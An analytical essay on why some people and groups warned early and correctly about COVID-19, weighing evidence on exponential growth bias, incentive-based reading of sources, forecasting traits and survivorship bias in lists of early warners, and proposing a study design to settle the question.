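On 13 February the technology site Recode published an article headlined "'No handshakes, please': The tech industry is terrified of the coronavirus". It suggested that some investors had gone too far and quoted someone who called rich technologists' fear of germs "paranoid". Vice added that the business leaders had no medical expertise and that the CDC did not advise avoiding contact with people who seemed well. That was accurate, but scientists were still disputing whether people who seemed well could spread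 the virus.

The investors were right to worry, though a handshake ban was a poor measure against a virus that spreads mainly through the air. The ban was also so easy to adopt that it reveals little about how likely they thought a pandemic was. The organisers of the Mobile World Congress, a large trade fair in Barcelona, first discouraged handshakes and then took the much more costly step of cancelling the event.

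Preparedness sites, whose readers store supplies for disasters, were earlier still. The Organic Prepper's *20 Million People QUARANTINED in China for Wuhan Coronavirus* (2020) was telling readers what to do "RIGHT NOW" by 24 January. The editor of SurvivalBlog, while still calling it the "Wuhan Virus", concluded that nothing could stop it becoming widespread in North America and expected successive waves in 2020, 2021 and perhaps beyond. That was a better forecast than many specialists made. But these sites exist to urge preparation, so their advice to prepare is weak evidence about this virus in particular.

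InfoWars, a conspiracy site that sells survival gear, was also stoking fear of the virus in late January. One reader of Falkovich's essay admitted taking the virus less seriously because extremist websites kept discussing it. Discounting a story because unreliable sources promote it is an understandable way to filter news, but it fails when those sources happen to be right.

Reddit users set up several forums for the outbreak. One of them, r/Coronavirus, grew from around 1,000 members in January to 1.5 million by March, according to Science News' *Meet three moderators fighting disinformation on Reddit’s largest coronavirus forum*. In a study of 312,000 posts described by CU Boulder, r/Coronavirus and a rival forum, r/China_flu, had similar content until 17 February, when Reddit made r/Coronavirus its official forum and moderators began removing more misleading material. A third forum, r/Wuhan_flu,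 attracted people who accused the other forums' moderators of working for the Chinese Communist Party, Vice reported.

The early members were following the outbreak before almost everyone else, and some of them picked up false claims along with true ones. Their early interest doesn't show that Reddit users in general were perceptive, because only people already interested in the outbreak would have joined.

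### How much a few posts can show about a group

Early forum posts that look prescient today show what particular members understood and what other readers could have learned from them, but not how many did. Suppose one in a hundred American adults was seriously preparing for a pandemic by early February. A forum with 5,000 regular readers would then have had about 50 such people even if its readers were no more perceptive than anyone else, and half a dozen of them could easily have written such posts. The same posts could also have come from a forum where 2,000 readers were preparing and hardly any of them wrote about it.

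Only a survey of LessWrong's readers at the time could have settled this, and there doesn't seem to have been one. Votes are the next best evidence, because they reflect the opinions of people who never post. On 25 February a user asked when the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the community's methods, should cancel an in-person workshop. The top answer relied on CDC guidance and recommended cancelling once the authorities had confirmed spread in the United States and begun to announce measures such as school closures. This was a reasonable answer, but the people who voted for it were waiting for the authorities to act first.

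## Which traits and methods went with being right

Early correct warnings came from people with very different backgrounds, including a physician at the veterans' department, a trade adviser who wanted a harder line on China, epidemic modellers in Hong Kong, a cryptocurrency investor and the editor of a survivalist blog. Commentators have therefore looked for something less visible that they shared, such as a way of reasoning, a past experience or freedom from certain pressures. Most proposed explanations are plausible, but nearly all also fit people who thought the virus would pass. So it matters a lot whether anyone measured a trait before knowing who had been right.

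### Reasoning about growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to extrapolate multiplying quantities as if they grew in a straight line. WHO's count of cases outside China rose from 37 on 27 January to 1,073 on 20 February, an average of about 43 a day. Someone who projected that daily increase forward would have expected about 2,300 cases by 19 March, while someone who noticed that the count was doubling every five days would have expected about 50,000. The actual count was 128,665, so the second person would also have guessed too low but would have had good reason to warn others.

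Psychologists have documented the bias since the 1970s, even among people with advanced training in mathematics, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review. In March 2020, several teams tested for it with questions about epidemics. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 Swiss university students, none in science or engineering, to consider a country with 974 infections. They told some of the students that infections were growing by 26% a day and asked them to estimate, without a calculator, how many there would be in 30 days. The answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000, and 90% of the guesses were too low.

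Other students read that infections doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median guess was 256,000, still much too low but far closer. When the question was how long the country would take to reach a million infections, the median answer was exactly right with either wording of the growth rate.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe a formula that economists use to express how strong the bias is:

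believed number = α × (exponential answer) + (1 − α) × (straight-line answer)

An α of 1 means a person has no bias, and an α of 0 means they assume linear growth. Here linear growth would give 974 × (1 + 30 × 0.26), or about 8,600. The median student who saw the growth rate guessed 15,000, which implies an α of less than 0.01, or almost entirely linear thinking. For the median student who saw the doubling time, α was about 0.25.

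The students showed the bias even though they knew about it. More than 80% of them thought that most other participants had guessed too low.

The experiments with real case counts found smaller errors. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans to recall the number of US cases on each of the five days up to 21 March. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%. This is weaker evidence of the bias than it looks, because people who had not followed the news and had only a rough total in mind would also have given similar numbers for every day.

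The team's later experiments are more convincing. In one, participants learned the current count and that it doubled every three days, and then forecast the count 15 days ahead. Half had to write down four intermediate forecasts, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173% higher on average than the other half's, and they were more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown.

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, paid 334 people in 43 countries for accurate forecasts. Each person saw three weekly case counts from a real but unnamed country and predicted the next two. On a log scale, the median forecast missed about 43% of the growth. People with university degrees did worse than those without, and people who saw plain numbers did better than those who saw a graph.

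However, the team took its case counts from Germany, France, Spain and the United States because the virus had hit all four hard by 21 March. Forecasters who allowed that an unnamed country might contain its outbreak were therefore bound to look biased, though the same caution would have looked wise if the counts had come from Taiwan, which did contain its outbreak.

Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, found that the direction of the error depended on when they asked. In late March, most participants forecast too few US cases. By the second week of April, growth was slowing, and the average forecast for nine days ahead was too high. The team later showed new participants the same numbers, presented as data from a hypothetical country, and got the same pattern, so the shape of the curve caused it rather than a change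 in the public mood.

| Experiment | Forecast | Typical answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schonger and Sele, growth rate | Infections after 30 days | 15,000 | 999,000 |
| Schonger and Sele, doubling time | Infections after 30 days | 256,000 | 997,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, later phase | Cases two weeks ahead | 18,000 | 55,900 |
| Fansher and colleagues, late March | US cases on 5 April | 270,000 | 341,000 |
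| Fansher and colleagues, early April | US cases on 16 April | 752,000 | 678,000 |

(The figures from Fansher and colleagues are means and the others are medians.)

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski thinks the bias mattered a great deal. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, he writes that one could often divide policy responses and public debates during the pandemic into "those who appreciated the implications of exponential growth – and those who didn't". He suggests counting doublings. If cases have gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, they are only three doublings, or three weeks, from 8,000, even though that number still seems far away.

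That is probably right about much of the public, but it does not explain who warned early. The experiments all date from mid-March or later, and nobody gave the same test to people who had warned in January and to similar people who had not. Avoiding the bias also can't have been enough to make someone warn early. Even if only one American adult in ten can judge exponential growth correctly, that is around 25 million people, and hardly any of them issued a warning. Infectious disease specialists work with such growth regularly and still disagreed about the virus. Good Judgment's superforecasters are comfortable with numbers, yet their bulletin of 13 March projected case counts by adding a fixed number each day.

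The bias is not strongly linked to people's behaviour either. Banerjee and colleagues found that people with a stronger bias were less likely to report staying at home and avoiding gatherings, but more likely to report wearing masks. Fansher and colleagues found a very weak link between high forecasts and social distancing in March, and none in April.

### Reading sources by their incentives

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gives the most detailed account of how someone without inside information could have reached the right conclusion in January. She published it a year later in her newsletter, The Insight. She asked what each source stood to gain or lose by a statement, and adjusted her trust in the source when its incentives changed. She applied this method to three pieces of news.

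On 14 January WHO repeated China's statement that there was no clear evidence of spread between people. Tufekci took this as a sign of a cover-up, because so much other news contradicted it. Thailand had just found a patient who had never visited the seafood market, health workers in Wuhan were catching the disease, and specialists in Taiwan and Hong Kong had already said it must be passing from person to person. She considered a cover-up and a delayed response an emergency, especially when a disease could be spreading exponentially.

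Then China closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Tufekci treated the closure as a costly signal. A government can deny an outbreak at little expense, but it would not shut down a major city unless it believed that the situation was very serious. She says this was the point at which she first spoke publicly about the risk of a pandemic. (She dates the closure to 20 January, three days too early.)

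Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the outbreak in Wuhan is out of control. Suppose also that the government has a 50% chance of closing the city if the outbreak is out of control and a 1% chance if it isn't. The closure is then 50 times more likely if the outbreak is out of control, so seeing it should raise the observer's estimate to about 85%. An official statement that the government would make in either case should not change the estimate.

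The last piece of news was a paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, many of whose authors worked for China's disease control agency. The paper reported that most patients had no link to the market and that the virus had been spreading between people since December. This embarrassed the Chinese authorities, and historians generally give more weight to statements that embarrass the people making them. Tufekci also thought that the closure had changed the government's incentives. Having admitted the problem, it would be blamed for any pandemic, so it had a reason to let its scientists warn other countries. She therefore believed the paper, along with the health minister's statement on 26 January that people could pass on the virus before they felt ill.

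The argument is good, and it has an advantage over always trusting or always distrusting China. Someone who believed everything Chinese officials said would have been reassured on 14 January, while constant distrust would have meant dismissing the minister's warning twelve days later, as some American specialists did.

But embarrassment is only evidence that a source is honest, and honest scientists can still be wrong. The same paper estimated that the epidemic had doubled every 7.4 days, and later studies found that the true time was less than half that. The closure was also an ambiguous sign of what would happen in the rest of the world. It suggested that the outbreak was severe, but also that the Chinese government would go to extraordinary lengths to stop it, which seems to have reassured many investors in February.

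Tufekci was writing from memory, prompted by the anniversaries of her tweets. The tweets show that she was worried in January, but not that she reasoned as neatly as she later described. Hundreds of millions of people also saw the news of the closure. Polls in the following days found that more than a third of American adults were very concerned about the virus, so many people may have understood the signal without any theory about it. Her method is worth taking seriously because readers can check each step against what was public at the time. How many others used it, and how often it leads them to wrong conclusions, is unknown.

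### Knowledge of SARS and skill at forecasting

Tufekci had taught her students for years that governments were able to contain SARS because patients reliably ran a high fever and did not infect others before they felt ill. When reports from China suggested that neither was true of the new virus, she realized that the methods used in 2003 might fail. Michael Osterholm knew far more about coronaviruses than she did, but he drew on the same history to doubt the reports that people were spreading the virus before they had symptoms.

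Osterholm treated SARS as a sample of how coronaviruses behave, so he started out thinking early transmission was unlikely. Tufekci treated it as a near miss and asked which conditions had prevented a pandemic. Her approach suited the problem better, but his was reasonable, since related viruses are normally a good guide to how a new one will behave. Expert knowledge mostly helped people see which question mattered. They still had to answer it from poor data, which could be harder for a specialist with strong expectations than for a newcomer.

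Philip Tetlock and his colleagues argue instead that some people are simply better at forecasting. The traits credited to superforecasters in Law's article include humility, reflectiveness and a willingness to change their minds. Tetlock describes them as actively open-minded and always trying to improve. Bryan Hartman, a computer science teacher on the team, said members deliberately supply evidence against each other's forecasts and rarely take it personally.

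The evidence for these traits is much better than the evidence for most other explanations in one respect. The tournament organisers tested thousands of volunteers before the events in question happened, so nobody could pick out the successful ones afterwards and ask what they had in common. AI Impacts ranks the factors that went with accuracy, roughly in this order:

1. a good record on similar questions
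2. making more forecasts on the same question
3. time spent deliberating
4. working in a team
5. intelligence
6. knowledge of the subject
7. an hour of training in probability and forecasting
8. scores on a test of resisting the obvious wrong answer
9. active open-mindedness

Subject knowledge ranks above open-mindedness on this list, though open-mindedness gets most of the attention. The tournament's best forecasters "scored higher on both intelligence and political knowledge" than the others, who were already well above average, the researchers wrote in a passage quoted by AI Impacts. This result does not support the idea that clever generalists do better for knowing less.

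Researchers writing in Scientific American found that people who updated their forecasts often were highly accurate, and that people who made small changes did better than those who made drastic ones. The frequent updaters also knew more about the subject and worked harder. The people who made small changes were not especially knowledgeable or open-minded, but they did well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

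Updating a forecast in small steps may be a bad habit in an emerging pandemic, though. It works well when each piece of news matters only a little, as is usually the case in politics. Some of the news in January 2020 mattered a great deal, and an observer who went from 10% to 15% when Wuhan was closed would have updated far too little.

The superforecasters had been selected for these traits, but their record on the virus was disappointing. They left the 3% forecast they made on 20 February unchanged for two weeks while the outbreak abroad sped up. Marc Koehler, a vice president of Good Judgment, told Law that forecasters excel when the outcome depends on how people and governments respond. That was the main uncertainty in February, but the superforecasters seem to have overestimated how well other countries would control the virus.

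One large error can't overturn years of tournament results, but it does suggest that the traits improve average accuracy on ordinary questions without making people especially good at recognizing a rare disaster. The two abilities could be quite separate, because ignoring small risks barely worsens a forecaster's Brier score.

### Contacts in China and memories of SARS

People with family or friends in China could have recognized the danger early without any special skill. They heard directly about full hospitals while the official count was misleading, and they had a stronger reason to pay attention. Qingyuan Zhao, a statistician, and Wei Dai, who bet that share prices would fall, both had ties to Wuhan.

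The best-known example of a whole community taking precautions early is in Prato, a textile town near Florence with one of the largest Chinese populations in Europe. Newspapers reported in spring 2020 that many Chinese residents had closed their businesses and stayed at home weeks before Italy's lockdown, some after returning from New Year visits to China. Local health officials knew of hardly any infections among them.

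Closing a business loses money, so it is much better evidence of concern than an answer to a pollster. But a low infection count could partly reflect a lack of testing, especially if some residents avoided hospitals. Prato also became famous because the precautions worked. Learning whether contacts in China generally made people act sooner would require comparing many Chinese communities abroad with their neighbours, including communities that attracted no reporters. The comparison might mostly show who had better information, but that would still be useful because it would suggest listening to people with direct contacts when official sources are unreliable.

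A related explanation is that people who remembered SARS or MERS recognized the danger sooner. Taiwan and South Korea are the usual evidence, and the specialists in Taiwan and Hong Kong whom Tufekci mentions add a little more. The explanation looks weaker when Canada and mainland China are included. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, yet in early February seven in ten Canadians told pollsters that the threat of the new virus was largely overblown. Mainland China had the most SARS cases, yet police there reprimanded a doctor for telling his colleagues that something similar had returned.

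Doctors in Wuhan reacted strongly to the word "SARS" on a test report, so memories of SARS probably made individuals more alert. A government could act on those memories only if its officials also had rules, tests and permission to speak. South Korea's advantage came largely from changes it made after MERS, and Canada and China evidently drew different lessons from SARS.

### Distrust, preparation and the cost of a false alarm

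Some people may have been right for reasons that had little to do with the virus. Someone who distrusted the Chinese government would have assumed that there were more cases than it admitted, which was true, and someone who distrusted Western health agencies would have ignored their reassurances. Either could have given an early correct warning without looking at any evidence about transmission.

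*A darkening spring*, by Priniski and Holyoak, offers some evidence from a survey of Americans on 13 March 2020, two days after WHO first called COVID a pandemic. The analysis covered 628 people who passed attention checks. Only seeing foreigners as a threat predicted taking the virus more seriously, after allowing for the other beliefs measured. This view included wanting to stop immigration and to avoid contact with Chinese people. Distrust of Democratic politicians and fear of a future vaccine predicted taking the virus less seriously. Distrust of medical organisations such as the CDC and WHO did not reliably predict either.

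The effect of seeing foreigners as a threat was small, and the survey was done three weeks too late to identify who gave early warnings. Still, it supports the suspicion that some people worried about the virus because they already worried about foreigners. These people tended to be conservative, and later in the pandemic conservatives were, on average, no more worried than others.

The finding about medical organisations may also depend on the date. In January the agencies were mostly reassuring, so distrusting them could make a person more alarmed. By mid-March they were telling people to stay at home, so the same distrust could make a person less alarmed. A general habit of distrust therefore doesn't reliably produce correct warnings. Tufekci's approach required her to judge when to believe the Chinese authorities as well as when to doubt them.

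A habit of preparing for disasters has a similar weakness. People who kept months of food in the basement were ready for the pandemic, but they had also prepared for many disasters that never came.

The remaining explanation is that many people saw the danger, but only some could say so without risking too much of their reputation. Suppose that a specialist would lose four times as much reputation from a wrong warning as they would gain from a correct one. The specialist can then expect to gain from speaking up only if they think a pandemic is more than 80% likely. A blogger whose potential gain and loss are equal should speak at anything above 50%, and an anonymous user with no reputation to lose can speak at any probability. The three could therefore hold the same beliefs and still differ in whether they gave a warning.

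Scott Aaronson wrote in a March 2020 post that by mid-to-late February he had accepted that millions might die, but took several more weeks to act on that. He thought his failure was emotional rather than intellectual, and in the comments he called himself "too fearful of embarrassment to serve as a reliable early warning system". He admired the people who had warned early for not caring whether others sneered at them.

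His readers told similar stories. One, an academic, suggested at a faculty lunch in mid-February that a large physics conference should be cancelled. Several colleagues laughed, and the head of department called it "fear-mongering". Another reasoned on 9 March that everyone in the United States would catch the virus and 1% would die, or about three million people. This sounded so crazy that he publicly predicted 30,000 deaths for the year instead. The count at the end of December was about 337,000, so his private estimate was about nine times too high and his public forecast about eleven times too low.

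These are anecdotes, and people may prefer to remember being timid rather than wrong. But they fit what specialists said at the end of 2020 about the fear of raising a false alarm. They also fit the fact that the core members of the Red Dawn group no longer took part in federal decisions. Aaronson also noticed that the medical experts who were right early were almost never the ones with power at WHO or the CDC. Anthony Fauci is a prominent exception. He had as much to lose as anyone, but he told a reporter on 2 February that a pandemic was almost certain.

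People speak sooner when they don't face this penalty, but that doesn't make them more accurate. The anonymous user in the example would also warn about every outbreak that had a 5% chance of spreading, and would be wrong about nineteen in twenty of them. If this explanation is correct, it is a reason to ask cautious specialists for their private probabilities rather than assume that the boldest speakers have the best judgement.

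### How well the explanations hold up

The table rates only how good the evidence is that each trait or method led people to warn early and correctly about this virus. In the growth experiments, the forecasting tournaments and the survey by Priniski and Holyoak, researchers chose participants without knowing who would turn out right. But the tournaments measured accuracy on other subjects, and the experiments and survey took place in mid-March or later, too late for early warnings. The evidence for all the other explanations comes from people or places that attracted attention because of what happened to them or what they had said.

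| Explanation | Main evidence | Strength | People chosen before the outcome was known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding exponential growth | Most people underestimate it, but many who understood it gave no warning | Moderate | Yes, from mid-March 2020 |
| Reading sources by their incentives | Tufekci's account, checkable but written a year later | Weak to moderate | No |
| Knowledge of SARS | Helped Tufekci, misled Osterholm | Weak, and mixed | No |
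| Open-mindedness and frequent updating | Good tournament results, but a poor forecast in February 2020 | Weak for this virus | Yes, on other questions |
| Contacts in China | Zhao, Wei Dai and reports from Prato | Moderate | No |
| A country's experience of SARS or MERS | Taiwan and South Korea fit, Canada and mainland China do not | Moderate for preparation, weak for foresight | No |
| Distrust of China or of health agencies | A small effect of hostility to foreigners, none of distrust in agencies | Weak | Yes, on 13 March 2020 |
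| A habit of preparing for disasters | Early warnings from sites that always urge preparation | Very weak | No |
| Little to lose from a false alarm | Consistent recollections from specialists and academics | Moderate for speaking early, none for accuracy | No |

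## Selection effects and survivorship bias

Most of the people credited with foreseeing the pandemic were noticed because they had been right about it. Admirers listed them in spring 2020, based on statements they happened to remember. Nobody had chosen a group of commentators in 2019 and tracked their accuracy. Any trait the listed people seem to share may therefore just be common among the people those admirers read.

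### How the lists were made

Aaronson published the best-known list of early warners on 30 March 2020, in an email he wished he had sent to a friend in early February. He would have told her to listen to eight people: Bill Gates, Balaji Srinivasan, the investor Paul Graham, the physicist Greg Cochran, Robin Hanson, the blogger Sarah Constantin, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the sociologist Nicholas Christakis. Srinivasan, Hanson and Yudkowsky had made dated statements before 20 February, but Aaronson gave no dates or quotations for anyone.

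In April Scott Alexander copied the names into his post on Slate Star Codex, as examples of smart people on Twitter "who got things exactly right". He added that none of them except Cochran was an expert in the field, but Christakis is a physician who has studied how flu spreads through social networks. In the comments under his own post, Aaronson had also praised two medical experts for being right very early: Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US drug regulator, and Michael Lin, a Stanford bioengineer. Alexander left them out, which made his list look more like a victory of outsiders over experts. Neither list included the reporter Helen Branswell, who had been following the virus since 4 January, according to Windows on Theory's *In defense of expertise* (2020).

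Later that month, in Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 152*, Alexander conceded that many of the people he had named got things right only in late February or early March, when some of the media were changing their minds too. He had used someone else's list to avoid judging who deserved a place. Readers had nominated others, including the physicist Steve Hsu for a post from January and the political blogger Curtis Yarvin for an article from 1 February. Some nominated themselves. One, who worked in risk management at a large bank, wrote that everyone in the department had stocked up on supplies by early February, and concluded that professional risk managers had got it right.

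Several of these people deserve credit, but people who compile lists from memory tend to remember vague remarks as predictions. A reader of Windows on Theory remembered Nassim Taleb's note of 26 January as a warning from around 5 January. Boaz Barak thought the note could have been written unchanged about SARS or swine flu. The note was still early, but China had already closed Wuhan, so it required much less foresight than a warning on 5 January would have.

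Wrong statements also tend to be overlooked or deleted. Alexander had already chosen Zeynep Tufekci as a model of good judgement when he came across her 2014 warning about Ebola by chance, through a blog post on the Mongol Empire. He reported it, but he could easily have missed it. Researchers who collected tweets about mpox, then called monkeypox, in 2022 noticed when they repeated the search that people had deleted several of the inaccurate ones. People have little reason to delete a prediction that came true, so the statements that remain online make almost everyone look better at predicting than they were.

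The largest distortion comes from leaving out similar people who were wrong or said nothing. A commenter, David Karger, raised this objection with Aaronson within hours, asking how many of the people usually considered unreliable had been wrong this time. Aaronson had recommended a type of person, the contrarian nerd or technology tycoon, but had excluded one tycoon, Elon Musk, by name. That was easy on 30 March, but a reader following the advice in early February would not have known whom to exclude. Nobody had counted how many people of this type there were, and eight correct people would be a remarkable record for a group of ten but only 1% of a group of 800.

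Aaronson replied that people who were right when their view was unpopular should still gain some trust, and that contrarians who were wrong should gain none or lose some. This is a fair rule for judging individuals. He was mistaken, though, to suggest multiplying the usual change in trust by about 1,000 because the subject was so important. A pandemic's importance is a good reason to want reliable forecasters, but a correct call about one is no better evidence of skill than an equally difficult call about something trivial.

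### What one correct call is worth

Suppose 1,000 commentators know nothing about epidemics, and each predicts that one outbreak in ten, chosen at random, will become a disaster. About 100 will have correctly predicted COVID, and an interviewer could collect 100 plausible accounts of how they knew. If the next outbreak is also a disaster, about ten will have predicted both.

Alexander similarly argued in his open thread that if opinions about an event range from denial to alarm, some people will always turn out to have been alarmed to the right degree. He thought the useful question was whether anyone could have identified them beforehand.

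People who warn about nearly everything present a different problem. Suppose a discerning person warns about 60% of real disasters and 10% of harmless outbreaks, while a habitual alarmist warns about 90% of both. We hear that someone warned about COVID and want to know which of the two they were.

1. Before looking at the record, we think the two are equally likely.
2. The discerning warner had a 60% chance of warning about COVID and the alarmist had a 90% chance. The correct call therefore favours the alarmist by 3 to 2, and the chance that we are dealing with an alarmist rises from 50% to 60%.
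3. We then learn that the same person kept quiet during five earlier outbreaks that proved harmless. A discerning warner would do this with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. An alarmist would do it with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The silence favours the discerning warner by about 59,000 to 1.
4. Together, the correct call and the five silences favour the discerning warner by about 39,000 to 1.

Silence about even one earlier outbreak would have reversed the first result, because that silence favours the discerning warner by 9 to 1. So learning what someone said about swine flu or Zika is more useful than rereading what they said about COVID.

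Silence does not rule out luck, though. The table adds one of the random commentators from the earlier example.

| | Warns about a real disaster | Silent in five harmless outbreaks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning warner | 60% | 59% | 35% |
| Habitual alarmist | 90% | 0.001% | 0.0009% |
| Random commentator | 10% | 59% | 6% |

About 59 of the 1,000 random commentators would have warned about COVID and stayed quiet through all five harmless outbreaks. A discerning warner is only six times as likely as a random commentator to have this perfect record. If random commentators outnumber discerning warners by more than six to one, most of the people with perfect records were guessing.

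The figure of 39,000 to 1 also depends on the assumption that each silence was a separate decision by someone who was paying attention. A blogger who began writing in 2015 was silent about swine flu in 2009 because they had not started blogging yet, so their silence is not evidence of their judgement.

There is some evidence that real forecasters behave like this. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. It uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of professionals' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. The forecasters who had succeeded spectacularly by going against the consensus were the worst over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

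Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are occasionally right. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that prizes for the forecaster of the year could go to "a procession of cranks". In Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, those who foresaw the break-up of Yugoslavia also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania that never came, according to an article quoted by Cochrane (2014).

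This result gives more reason to be suspicious of people who were certain that a disastrous pandemic was coming than of people who warned that one was possible. An economist who forecasts an extreme interest rate is betting that it will happen. Someone who said in February 2020 that there was a 10% chance of a disastrous pandemic, and that people should prepare, was not betting that one would happen, and a careful forecaster could easily have agreed.

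### Whether early warners were right again

The best-known earlier warning by someone on the lists is Tufekci's autumn 2014 column, "Ebola: The Real Reason Everyone Should Panic". Tufekci quoted a CDC projection that there could be a million cases within months and told readers to "let that sink in". There turned out to be about 30,000, nearly all in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea.

The Last Word on Nothing's *The Ebola Numbers* (2014) reports that the CDC projected 550,000 to 1.4 million Ebola cases by January if the international response did not improve. The CDC had also published a scenario in which the epidemic could be over in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January, but a writer for the Oxford blog Practical Ethics noted that this scenario had made no headlines.

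A reader could have seen that a million was at the high end. Known cases had risen from 3,069 at the end of August to 7,157 at the end of September, and three more months of the same growth would have brought them to about 91,000. Many cases were going unreported, but 91,000 is less than a tenth of a million. Other forecasts were also poor. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that only 37% of published forecasts for the epidemic came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven "best case" forecasts were still too high.

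The column may not have been a false alarm. In the passages that digby quotes in *Yes, we should panic*, Tufekci agreed that Americans had little to fear from Ebola. She was alarmed that the world was doing so little in West Africa while the epidemic could still be fully contained. The response then grew a great deal, and the epidemic ended.

Alexander did not count the column as a failed prediction, partly because warnings like Tufekci's may have helped. He thought that she could not tell which epidemics would be bad "any better than anyone else", and that her strength was taking a danger seriously before there was proof. This is a good defence of the column as advice, but it is too generous as a test of foresight, because the forecaster gets credit whether or not the disaster arrives.

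Even if the column counts as a false alarm, it is only weak evidence against her, because the discerning warner in the worked example has a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm over five harmless outbreaks. She also did well later in the pandemic. Alexander credits her with being the first mainstream media figure to publicize that masks were probably helpful, and the CDC began recommending them in April 2020.

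Balaji Srinivasan's most famous later prediction failed. In March 2023, after three American banks collapsed, a pseudonymous Twitter user called James Medlock offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Quartz recounts that Srinivasan accepted and bet that one bitcoin would be worth $1 million within 90 days, which required its price to rise about 38-fold. He conceded early, on 2 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Coinbase Official Closes Out $1 Million Bitcoin Bet Early* (2023). Unchained put the price then at about $28,700, up 10% since the bet. He paid $1.5 million, split equally among Medlock, a charity and a group of bitcoin developers.

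Srinivasan called the payment a "provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy. The payment suggests he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He also supported his forecast by pointing out that only two months had passed between the first COVID patient and a national lockdown. Okoth (2023) quotes several such comparisons. They show that crises can develop quickly, which was useful to know in January 2020, but they don't make any particular crisis likely. He was closer to being right about bitcoin, which passed $100,000 in December 2024. Someone who bought it when he made the bet and kept it would have done very well, though the dollar had not collapsed.

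Eric Feigl-Ding continued to raise alarms and to make factual errors. McGill University's *Eric Feigl-Ding, the Epidemiologist Who Moves Fast and Breaks Things* lists several. In an early tweet he called the new virus eight times as infectious as SARS. The preprint that alarmed him gave an R0 of 3.8, but eight times the usual estimates for SARS would be at least 16. Later he misread a CDC graph as showing that young people were as likely as older people to be hospitalized. In May 2022 he tweeted that mpox could remain infectious in the air for up to 90 hours. That tweet had 4,909 retweets, while his follow-up explaining that scientists had created the conditions artificially had 259. Anyone compiling a list from memorable statements is much more likely to have seen the first tweet than the second.

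But Feigl-Ding was ahead of many forecasters in recognising that mpox was serious enough for WHO to act, although it never became a disaster on anything close to the scale of COVID. An organisation he belonged to, the World Health Network, declared mpox a pandemic while WHO was still hesitating. WHO declared an international emergency on 23 July 2022. Forecasters on a platform described in *Monkeypox* (Burton, 2022) had most recently put the chance of any new WHO emergency by the end of that month at nearly 30%, and had never put it above 46%. The McGill profile is mostly critical of Feigl-Ding, but it also credits him with raising the alarm about problems that slow institutions neglect.

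These three people were not chosen at random either. Their later mistakes are famous partly because their early warnings were, and a failed $1 million bet gets more coverage than a modest forecast that comes true. Their records are enough to refute the idea that being right about COVID made someone generally reliable, but not to show whether early warners are more or less reliable than other people on average.

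### Scored forecasts after February

Scored forecasts avoid some of this problem. In April 2020, Alexander and two LessWrong users, Zvi Mowshowitz and Bucky, answered the same 20 questions, most of them about the pandemic. Alexander scored the answers a year later in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, using a log score adjusted so that answering 50% to everything earned zero and perfect answers earned about 14. He and Bucky scored below zero, and Mowshowitz scored just above it after a late change to the rules. All three had been about 90% sure that lockdowns would end by November.

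Log scores penalize confident mistakes heavily, and Alexander warned that differences in score over 20 questions could be coincidence. Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's answers before giving his own. Alexander had not advised his readers to prepare until early March, so the exercise mostly tests the reputation of the community around him rather than that of people who warned in January.

The evidence from larger studies is mixed on whether accuracy persists. McAndrew and Reich found that at least one expert usually beat their panel's pooled forecast on any one question, but that no expert was as consistently accurate as the pool, which suggests that different modellers did best on different questions. The British survey by Recchia and colleagues shows a little more consistency. The number of correct ranges per expert had a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with the roughly 0.98 expected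 if an expert's success on one of the four questions had been unrelated to success on the others, so some experts did consistently better than others. But those experts may just have given wider ranges, and the questions overlapped and were answered in one sitting.

Accuracy also depended on what was being forecast. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, which compares models with experts, summarizes two earlier studies of COVID forecasts, one in Germany and Poland and one in Britain. It reports that in both studies, human forecasters tended to predict cases better than the models did, but their combined forecasts of deaths were worse than the models'. If the same people can do better than a model on one number and worse on a closely related one, a single correct call about COVID is weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about the next question.

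### A study that would settle the matter

A proper study would choose people before looking at what they had said. For example, researchers could take every infectious disease specialist quoted by a fixed set of newspapers in a given year, every health reporter at those newspapers, and every blogger or investor whose audience was above a certain size. They would have to use audience sizes from before each outbreak, since many people became famous by being right about COVID.

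The researchers would then collect everything these people had said about each major outbreak since SARS in 2003, including bird flu, swine flu, MERS, Ebola, Zika, COVID and mpox. They would use web archives to recover deleted posts. They would also note when someone had said nothing about an outbreak, but only if that person was publishing at the time.

Assistants would remove the names of the speaker and the disease from each statement, along with any detail that revealed the outcome. Raters would then record how likely and how severe a disaster the statement implied and what it said people should do, following rules set in advance for vague wording. Researchers would compare the ratings with what happened only after the ratings were complete. This would prevent raters from using the outcome to decide whether "this could be serious" was a prediction or a platitude.

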